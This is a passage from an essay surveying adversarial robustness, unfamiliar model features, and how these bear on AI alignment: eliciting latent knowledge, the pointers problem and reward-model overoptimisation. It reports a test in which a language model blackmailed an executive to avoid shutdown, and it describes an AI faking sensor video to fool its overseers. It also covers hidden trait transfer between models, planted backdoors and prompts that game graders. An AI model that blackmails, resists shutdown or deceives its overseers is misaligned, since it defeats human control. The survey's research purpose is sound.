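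Even this comparison is probably somewhat biased against the networks. The images exploit disagreements between robust networks, and other robust networks are likely to share some of the same weaknesses, but nobody searched for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may have their own weaknesses, which are hard to find because an experimenter cannot easily optimise an image against one person's brain. Searching only for images that divide networks may therefore explain some of the 14-point gap, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

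Work on metamers also suggests that many errors are specific to one network. A metamer is an image that looks different from another but produces nearly the same internal response in a network. Engstrom and colleagues were searching for such images when they altered pictures to match a target's representation. According to Reznik and colleagues, Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that how well people recognised one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually could not either, so the differences that a network ignores are partly specific to that network.

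### Whether more robustness brings more agreement

Adversarial training seems at first to bring networks' classifications closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues describe a study by Golan and colleagues (2020) that used images designed to make standard and adversarially trained networks disagree on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained network's classifications.

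Agreement with people may not keep rising as models become more robust. Across the 17 additional networks, agreement had no significant correlation with accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary images or the number of parameters. There were two measures of agreement, and the six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. All 17 networks came from near the top of a public robustness ranking, so they cover a narrow range of robustness, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship. The finding is a reason not to use the ranking to measure human-likeness, but it does not show that robustness and human-likeness are unrelated across all networks.

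Reznik and colleagues suggest another training objective that might do more. Generative classifiers learn what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart, which could constrain their outputs on images far from the training photographs. Golan and colleagues found that these classifiers predicted human choices better than ordinary ones did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is not yet known whether the advantage holds for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

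### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Another way to compare a network with people is to look at the variety of images it confidently assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample from this set by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

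They then estimate the number of dimensions that the sampled images occupy. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the sample along its separate directions:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. Another estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gives only a lower bound for the networks. The table shows results for images of CIFAR-10 size, for which the maximum dimension is 3,072.

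| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard network, one class | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | At least 412 |
| Most robust networks, average class | About 250 | At least 150 or so |

CLIP does not output class probabilities in the same way, so Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and the text, whereas photographs typically reach about 0.3. At CLIP's normal image size, the sets of images that met this threshold had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. A string of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the sampled images looked like noise.

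Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why adversarial examples exist. If the images that a network labels "cat" spread through almost every direction of image space, any photograph of a dog is close to one of them. They illustrate this with a simple geometric model in which each class is an ellipsoid and the starting point is random. As the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the expected squared distance from the starting point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50.

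### Whether the comparison is fair

The network's 3,060 dimensions and the 10 for people are hard to compare because they describe different sets of images. The first figure covers images found by a search that starts from noise, while the second covers only photographs. People would also confidently recognise a cat in a line drawing, in a silhouette or through heavy television static, and nobody can run the same search on a person.

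If a network's output varies continuously, an image it classifies with confidence above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however robust the network is. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The two dimension estimates instead describe how evenly a particular sample spreads out, which depends partly on the collection method.

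A rough calculation shows that the gap is far too large to close by broadening the human set to include noisy images. Suppose pixel values in photographs of cats have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a participation ratio of 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value would leave most of the cats recognisable and raise the ratio only to about 13, because the noise is small compared with the variation between photographs. The nearest-neighbour estimate could rise much more, since it depends on fine differences between similar images, so the participation ratio is the safer measure here.

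The most direct evidence, which doesn't depend on counting dimensions, is that a standard network gives more than 90% probability to "cat" for an image in which a person sees only noise. The network and the person really do disagree about that image, although a classifier that can't answer "none of these" has to assign noise to one of its classes.

Comparing networks with one another avoids the problem of measuring the human set. Salvatore and colleagues applied the same procedure to 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from the random starting images. Networks trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

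The confidence threshold could account for part of the trend. It is 0.9 for every network, but standard networks often give correct test pictures a probability of 95% or more, whereas the robust ones give them only 60% to 70%. An image must therefore score as far more typical of its class than a real photograph to pass the threshold on a robust network, but not on a standard one. This stricter requirement would probably produce a less varied set of images. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on photographs would test this.

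Even with this caveat, more of the sampled images were recognisable in more robust networks. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, images from every class were unrecognisable, and participation ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000. In a network with 60% accuracy under attack, a dog and a horse were recognisable, from classes with ratios of about 300. In one with 71%, a horse, a dog and a deer were recognisable, from classes with ratios between 80 and 140. In these last two networks, the recognisable images came from the classes with the lowest ratios, and most of the other samples still looked like noise.

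## Predictive concepts that people do not perceive or do not endorse

Comparing people and models on the same images can show whether people perceive what a model responds to, but not whether they would want the model to respond to it. A grandmaster may welcome a chess pattern that nobody had noticed, and a safety tester may object when a model's good behaviour depends on something anyone can see. The table gives a real case of each combination of perception and endorsement.

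| | People would approve of the use | People would object to the use |
|---|---|---|
| **People perceive it** | Ears and tails, for naming the animal in a photograph | Signs that a test scenario is staged, as a reason to behave well |
| **People do not perceive it** | New chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, for choosing moves | A patient's race in a chest x-ray, for diagnosis |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail when the researchers suppressed internal activity linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". Without this intervention, it never did. A reader can notice that the scenario is contrived, but people testing a model do not want its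 good behaviour to depend on recognising the test.

Whether a pattern is perceptible depends on the observer, since training or an instrument can make a hidden pattern visible. People may also endorse a concept for one use and not for another. A hospital could object to a diagnosis that draws on race and still want race recorded, so that it can check whether a model serves all groups equally well.

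Whether a feature is non-robust depends on the perturbation set, not on whether people perceive or endorse the feature. In the earlier example of the two pupils, ink colour was non-robust but easy to see. A feature that nobody perceives may stay predictive under every allowed change, in which case it is robust, though unfamiliar.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, political and legal category. Their three chest x-ray collections held about 680,000 images of about 209,000 patients. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

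Networks predicted race from x-rays with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the collection used in training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from the other collections. They also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists widely believe that they cannot identify race from such images themselves, although Gichoya and colleagues present this as a tacit belief, not a test result.

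The obvious explanations were weak predictors. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Among patients with no recorded disease, the image model still scored about 0.94. However, a model trained on data in which disease was equally common across groups had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer training images, but disease could also account for more of the signal than the other tests suggest.

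Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find out where the signal was:

- Removing coarse structure and keeping only fine detail left performance high, even when radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an x-ray.
- Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.
- Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
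- In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance as the whole.

These results do not show whether the feature is robust in the defined sense. Random noise is much weaker than the worst perturbation of the same size, and repeating a signal across the image protects it from cropping but not from an attacker who can change every pixel. A direct test would be to train a network adversarially to predict race and measure how much accuracy it keeps under attack. Without such a test, it is safer to call the feature "unfamiliar".

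A model that can recognise race may not use it in diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues infer that models appear to use it, because earlier studies found that diagnostic models perform unequally across racial groups. The inference is plausible, but their own experiments did not test it. Those experiments better support their conclusion that information about race would be hard to remove, since no single image region, level of detail or known bodily difference accounted for it.

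Other results are less clear-cut. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest x-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues attributed to how that study trained its model. A later study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Its models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly, and the experiments suggested that the models relied on characteristics that differ between racial groups. This does not refute the x-ray finding, because ultrasound and x-rays may carry different information, but it makes it risky to assume that a model which predicts race has found a distinct visual sign of it.

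### Eyes and hearts

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues predicted cardiovascular risk factors from photographs of the retina. Gichoya and colleagues cite this work and two studies from 2020 and 2021 as evidence that retinal images can reveal sex, age and markers such as hypertension and smoking status.

A patient would probably welcome a warning about heart disease from a routine eye photograph, but might object if an insurer used the same photograph to detect smoking. Both uses could rely on the same feature of the image, so approving of the feature for one use does not mean approving of it in general.

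Accurate predictions on ordinary retinal photographs do not show whether the features behind them are robust. The echocardiogram study is a useful comparison because the heart changes with age in known ways and differs between the sexes. Clinicians do not routinely estimate age from echocardiograms, but they have reference values that account for it. The network's unfamiliar ability therefore probably rests on anatomy that medicine already describes. The retinal case may be similar, but a small perturbation may still disrupt features that arise from anatomy people could measure.

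### New chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from the network that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

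Four players is a small sample, and solving more positions does not prove that a player has learned the same concept as the network, because two different ideas can lead to the same move. Still, the result is evidence that people can learn a concept they have never used.

The label "non-robust" does not fit AlphaZero's chess concepts well. Chess has no obvious counterpart to a slight change in pixel values, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. A feature that reacts strongly to such a change may be correct. The concepts are unfamiliar in a favourable way, because players can already see every piece and only have to learn which relations between the pieces matter.

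### Traits passed through lists of numbers

Language models can also pick up signals from data in which people see nothing of interest. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow their procedure:

1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
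2. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They train a "student" model on these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's preferred animal far more often after training. The student is trained only to predict the teacher's numbers, but the teacher's preference slightly affects those numbers, so a student that acquires the preference can predict them a little better. As with image classifiers, the accuracy objective does not penalize this.

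Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They trained the student with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. When the trait was a love of wolves, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% at rank 32, but it was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. The rank-32 student's share fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the prompt used in training. When the prompts matched, transfer reached 97.9% in one combination.

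Other work looks for the signal in particular tokens, the words, digits or fragments that a language model processes one at a time. A divergence token is one at which models with different traits make different predictions. *Imprinting* (2026) extends this research from number lists to ordinary task answers, written by one teacher model that accepts harm and another that avoids it. Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens, but excluding them from training removed a substantial part of the difference between the students trained on the two teachers' answers. Divergence tokens can have no obvious connection to harm. For example, the word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's.

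*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much a trait changes the likelihood of each token. In about 7,300 sequences for each of two traits, the five most affected tokens accounted for 71% of the total change for one trait and 67% for the other. But the signal extends beyond a few places. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that transfer, on its own scale, grew from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. When the researchers masked the first divergence token in each example, transfer still grew from 1.1 to 7.1.

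Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a non-robust feature. The input is a training sequence, and the signal in it predicts the teacher's trait. A designer might decide that swapping a few numbers in a random list should make no difference, but an attacker who changed the most informative tokens could probably weaken the signal and might reverse it. The signal that remains after masking tokens during training suggests that a few edits would not always be enough, although masking is not a worst-case change. People would also object to some of these traits much more than others. An enthusiasm for wolves is harmless, but nobody would knowingly use ordinary task answers to teach a model to accept harm.

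### Small parts of visible patterns

Some features that seem alien may be fragments of things people see easily. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two kinds of non-robust feature. One kind responds to statistical quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to the visible object. The other, which they call "entangled" with robust features, responds to small, predictive parts of a larger meaningful pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

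One test for entangled features used classifiers trained on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues. The classifiers were then tested on images rebuilt to keep only robust features. These rebuilt images came from networks trained against perturbations of four sizes, from 1/16 to 1 in $L_2$ distance. If non-robust features had nothing in common with robust ones, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing. ImageNet-9 is a set of animal photographs in nine groups.

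| Training labels | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, rebuilt images | ImageNet-9, original images | ImageNet-9, rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4% to 23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3% to 31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% to 14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8% to 24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The fixed-target row is again the better evidence, because leaked robust features would lower its scores. The classifier scored only one to four points above chance on CIFAR-10, but about twice chance on ImageNet-9, which is much stronger evidence.

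The experiment shows that the two kinds of feature overlap, but not what the shared patterns depict. Springer and colleagues use the nose and the whiskers as illustrations, and did not measure how strongly the classifiers responded to either. The rebuilding step may also be imperfect, because altering a random picture until the robust network represents it like the original could carry over faint patterns along with visible ones. Springer and colleagues claim only that at least some non-robust features are entangled, and the results support that.

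If many are, the table's rows are less distinct for photographs than they first appear. A person and a network may both respond to the dog's nose, but the network may depend on slight variations in the nose's texture that the person would ignore. That would also fit Veerabadran and colleagues' finding that people respond weakly to some perturbations designed for networks.

### Whether an explanation can be faithful and understandable

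Ilyas and colleagues claim that no explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features can be both meaningful and faithful. They also warn that some methods make explanations more readable by imposing human preferences on them, which can hide predictive features that the model uses. People therefore cannot choose how to explain a model independently of how they train it.

A simple argument makes the claim precise. Suppose that an explanation is faithful if it allows a person to predict the model's answer to any input, and meaningful if it refers only to what a person can perceive. Let $h(x)$ stand for everything that a person perceives in the input $x$, and let $f$ be the model. An adversarial example $x'$ that looks the same as the original gives

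$$h(x)=h(x')\quad\text{but}\quad f(x)\neq f(x')$$

Under these definitions, any prediction based only on $h$ must be the same for both inputs, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

However, each definition can be interpreted in a way that avoids the conclusion. Faithfulness could mean predicting the model's answers only on ordinary inputs. "The model names the animal or vehicle that you can see" would correctly predict most of a standard classifier's answers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but hardly any of them under a strong attack. This explanation summarises the model's usual behaviour well but misdescribes what that behaviour depends on.

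What people perceive can also change. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study learned to solve positions they had previously found harder, so a concept that was outside $h$ at the start may have entered it later. Instruments such as screens can amplify a pattern until it is easy to see, but people may still not understand it. Radiologists could see the fine detail in the filtered x-rays but recognised nothing in it.

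Entangled features can be partly explained. The explanation "the model looks at the nose" may be true and easy to follow. A reader would correctly predict from it that covering the nose affects the answer, but not that a faint change to the nose's texture has the same effect.

In the x-ray study, Gichoya and colleagues tested saliency maps, a kind of explanation that highlights the image regions that seem to matter most to a network's answer, by covering the highlighted regions. Performance fell, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher, and no region was consistently informative. The maps were understandable but left out part of what the network used.

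People can know what a feature tracks without knowing which pattern in the input it responds to. For example, "this network can tell patients' race" is a faithful explanation that anyone can understand, even though nobody can point to the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues' claim is strongest for explanations of the pattern and much weaker for explanations of what the feature tracks. Knowing what a feature tracks is often enough to decide whether to approve of a use. It helps least with the faint patterns in CIFAR-10, where researchers can say that a feature tracks "dog" but not which property of the dog or the photograph it reflects.

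### What a language model can put into words

Language models seem to offer an easier route, since they can describe their own processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, examines which internal representations are available for such descriptions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a model's activity at layer $\ell$ affects its final layer:

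$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers the model computes at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The average is over positions and 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the final layer into a score for each token gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can describe.

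Typically about 25 directions in the J-space are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. But they strongly affect what the model reports. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they made the swap inside the J-space, compared with 5% when they made it outside at the same strength.

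In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length and continued it, breaking its own line at about the right point. No numbers appeared in the J-space as it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". They then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. The model's answer changed to "65", but the replacement had no effect on where it broke the line. Results were similar across 11 passages. The model's answers about line length can therefore depend on different parts of its activity than its line breaks do, so even a correct answer may not describe the process behind the behaviour.

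Much of the other 90% or more seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, which researchers can describe in ordinary words even if the model does not. Information can also enter the J-space when a question requires it, as the line lengths did. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers expect it to miss part of what the model could report. Anthropic studied its own models, but a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

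The J-space can also contain an understandable word for something people could not have perceived. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, a word for the protein's biological function appeared there. A person who sees that word learns what the model inferred and can check it in a laboratory, but does not learn which letters led to the inference.

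## What this implies for specifying intended behaviour

We can know what a model has inferred without knowing what it will do with the inference. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Designers can seldom write the intended behaviour as a rule, so they train systems on examples of it or reward answers that people approve of. A classifier learns to recognise dogs from labelled photographs in much the same way. The argument that the classifier's failures could carry over to systems that give advice or take actions has five steps.

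1. Any set of examples of good behaviour fits more than one rule.
2. Some of those rules use concepts that people do not share.
3. Training rewards all rules that agree on the examples equally.
4. The rules differ mainly on unusual inputs, or on inputs that something has optimised.
5. A capable system will meet such inputs, or find them through its own search for high-scoring plans.

If all five hold, a system can behave well throughout training without following the intended rule, and more examples of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

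### What carries over from images

Step 1 does not depend on images, since Goodman and Mitchell made the same point about every kind of learning from examples. The relabelling experiment supports step 2 for photographs. For behaviour in general, step 2 is an analogy, and the nearest evidence is that a language model's traits can transfer to another model through lists of numbers. Step 3 may be too weak, because non-robust features seemed to improve accuracy on the medical images that Mouton and colleagues studied. If they did, training favours them.

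Step 4 is strongly supported for small perturbations. Standard networks that lose nearly all their accuracy under attack still do well on ordinary test images, so those tests reveal almost nothing about the problem.

The image evidence is least informative about step 5. In those experiments, the attacker is a separate program that knows the network's parameters and works within a stated limit. In the alignment version, the search for high-scoring plans takes the attacker's place, and nobody has set a limit. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways a model with a low training loss might still act unsafely: the inputs may shift, an adversary may supply a worst-case prompt, the reward may be misspecified, or human oversight may fail. Non-robust features are most directly relevant to the worst-case prompt. A system that used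 only familiar concepts could still fail in the other ways.

The right answer can also be harder to judge for actions than for images. A person can see that a perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and adversarial training relies on this when it keeps the original label. Actions have no obvious equivalent of a harmless small change. Changing one digit of a bank transfer can turn a correct payment into a ruinous one, and people may not be able to reliably judge a plan that is too complicated for them to follow.

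### Alien concepts and capability

How often step 2 holds might depend on how capable the system is. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who works on interpretability, but warns that it is his own interpretation.

On Olah's account, very simple models such as linear regressions are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. More powerful models are easier to understand again. His example is InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, whose concepts are more interpretable than those of the older AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until models reach roughly human level, after which their concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

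If non-robust features belong to the confused stage, they should fade as models improve. The evidence is mixed. Fel and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their strategies for recognising objects became less like those of humans. AlphaZero's chess concepts fit the last stage better, though grandmasters seem to have learned some of them. A concept's clarity may therefore matter more than its familiarity, because a person can study a clear, unfamiliar concept but can do little with a sum of several hundred scattered pixel values.

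A system can also exceed human level at one task and fall far below it at others. The networks that predict race from x-rays do something radiologists believe they themselves cannot do, but can do almost nothing else. Alien concepts could therefore appear in one field long before a system matches people in general.

Hubinger adds that the decline at the far end of the curve might disappear if an AI-assisted overseer did the interpreting. A related hope is that systems somewhat more capable than people would still mostly use concepts people can understand, and could help oversee their successors.

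*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the same worry about concepts that have no counterpart in ordinary human thought. It also says that even if a system has the right concept, nobody knows how to direct the system's actions robustly at the things the concept refers to.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, develops this second worry in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they never observe, such as whether a stranger is happy, and they care about the facts themselves, not only their own estimates of them. For example, if someone wants a missing friend to be alive, a convincing forged letter from the friend would not give them what they want.

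Wentworth models a person as choosing the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_M\big[u(Z)\mid a\big]$$

Here $M$ is the person's model of the world, $u$ measures how much the person values an outcome, and $Z$ stands for the things the model refers to, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Most of these are latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes directly. To help the person, an AI has to work out what $Z$ corresponds to outside the person's head. Sometimes $Z$ corresponds to nothing, since a person may sincerely value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts.

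Wentworth shows how some natural ways of learning values fail on this point:

- An AI could show people pictures from different possible worlds and ask for a ranking. Viewers would mark down a world whose news shows mass graves, but would miss a mass killing that left no trace in the pictures. The AI might conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.
- It could describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those instead. They would then have to predict the consequences, which may not even fit their picture of the world. A premodern thinker could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.
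- It could infer values from what people do. But nobody's choices reveal how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect.

If the AI adopts the human model, its predictions may be poor, but if it uses a better model of its own, the quantities that people value may not be defined in it. Wentworth thinks at least some concepts avoid this problem because they pick out patterns any learner could find. He uses trees as an example, since examining one tree teaches an observer about others.

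A perturbation set partly solves a small instance of the pointers problem by specifying that "dog" refers to something that stays the same when pixel values change slightly. This works because nearly everything people mean by "dog" is visible in the picture. It would work much less well for "happiness", since a smile and a grimace of pain can look the same in a photograph.

### A reporter with two ways to be right

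*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the problem into a concrete training task. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

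The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly in such a case. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened.

Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets may describe the world with different variables. The human net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

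This training could produce two kinds of reporter, a direct translator or a human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. To find the diamond, it searches the points in space and reports which human description fits. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's state and uses only the actions and the video. It predicts what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

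| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the AI feeds the camera a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

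Training covers only the first three rows. Write $z_i$ for the predictor's state in training example $i$, $o_i$ for what a person sees, and $y_i$ for the correct answer. If $T$ is the translator and $H$ the simulator, then

$$T(z_i)=H(o_i)=y_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

The two reporters therefore have exactly the same loss, and more easy cases would leave them tied.

A few labelling mistakes would break the tie in favour of the simulator. Suppose the robbery fooled the labellers in ten of 10,000 training examples, and each reporter puts 99% probability on its answer. The simulator copies the mistakes and has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.010. The translator answers those ten questions correctly, so its loss rises to about 0.015.

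Judging plans with the simulator would also steer the vault towards plans that fake the video rather than protect the diamond. Suppose one plan keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time and the camera shows the truth, while a second plan always loses the diamond but always fakes the video. The simulator would score the first plan 0.9 and the second 1.0, whereas the translator would score them 0.9 and 0.

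More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a strong enough planner might fool any fixed set of sensors. Better-informed people could label some of the harder cases, but a reporter might then simulate those people, and would fail wherever they could be fooled.

Another remedy uses the fact that the simulator's answers depend on less information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe, this simulator answers "no" at random about one time in twenty. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but carry no more information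 about the diamond.

In this case, as with non-robust features, two rules agree on all the training data but differ elsewhere. But here the undesirable rule is the one made entirely of human concepts. The reporter can therefore fail without using alien concepts, and a preference for human-like reasoning could make this failure more likely.

### A limit on feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using a causal influence diagram of the training environment. The diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and the reward.

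In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reported measurements $M_1, M_2, M_3$, such as temperature and rainfall. The developers can see the measurements and can reward correct answers about them:

$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer equals the measurement asked about}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The variable $Y$, whether the sun was shining, influences the measurements, but nobody recorded it. The reward cannot depend on $Y$ directly, so the graph has no arrow from $Y$ to $U$. "Latent" here means latent for the people who ask the questions. They may have the same data as the AI and still be unable to use it, like someone who receives a drone's raw laser readings but cannot tell the shape of the objects around the drone.

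Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match what the system believes. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee that the agent is honest, even when all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy may instead produce an agent that predicts the outcome of the evaluation. The theorem covers any strategy that is indifferent between "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents that act optimally under every shift in the environment.

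The result rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often training would go wrong. The theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent between honest reporters and others, so it does not apply to a method whose inductive bias favours honest ones. It also does not cover methods that inspect the system's internals.

Olah hopes for this kind of inspection. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher has to find the alteration with interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Finding it would provide information that no amount of correct feedback on ordinary pictures contains. Training a network to produce good results under these tools is riskier, because the network might learn only to appear transparent.

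### Optimising against a learned judge

Many AI systems learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people will approve of. Its score can differ from what people want for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict approval, much as a classifier mislabels an adversarial image. Or it may correctly predict that people will approve when they are wrong to, as in the vault example.

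The first error can do great damage even if it is very rare. Suppose the true value of a system's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs correctly except for one in 100,000, which it scores ten points too high. The system draws a number of outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Outputs searched | Chance that a faulty one is among them | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
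|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The score keeps rising while the true value falls by more than half. A test on 1,000 random outputs would find no error 99 times out of 100. The last row would be much worse if the undeserved points went to harmful outputs rather than average ones.

The outcome depends on what kind of errors the judge makes. If every score has a small, independent, normally distributed error with variance 0.25, the expected true value of an output is 80% of its score, however high the score. More search then keeps helping, though the true value rises less than the score. Rare, large errors, such as those on adversarial examples, are the dangerous kind.

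In a 2026 experiment, Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that score highly on CLIP, which is not a reward model but does score how well a picture fits a description. For a short description of a cat, white noise already scores about 0.25, not far below the 0.3 typical of photographs. The search started from noise and reached at least 0.6 without producing anything a person would recognise. A system told to maximise this score could therefore do so without producing a picture of a cat.

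The problem also affects language models. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any chosen next word, exponentially many gibberish strings could lead a model to give that word a high probability. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) on prompts that fool language-model graders into giving better grades.

### Having a concept and acting on it

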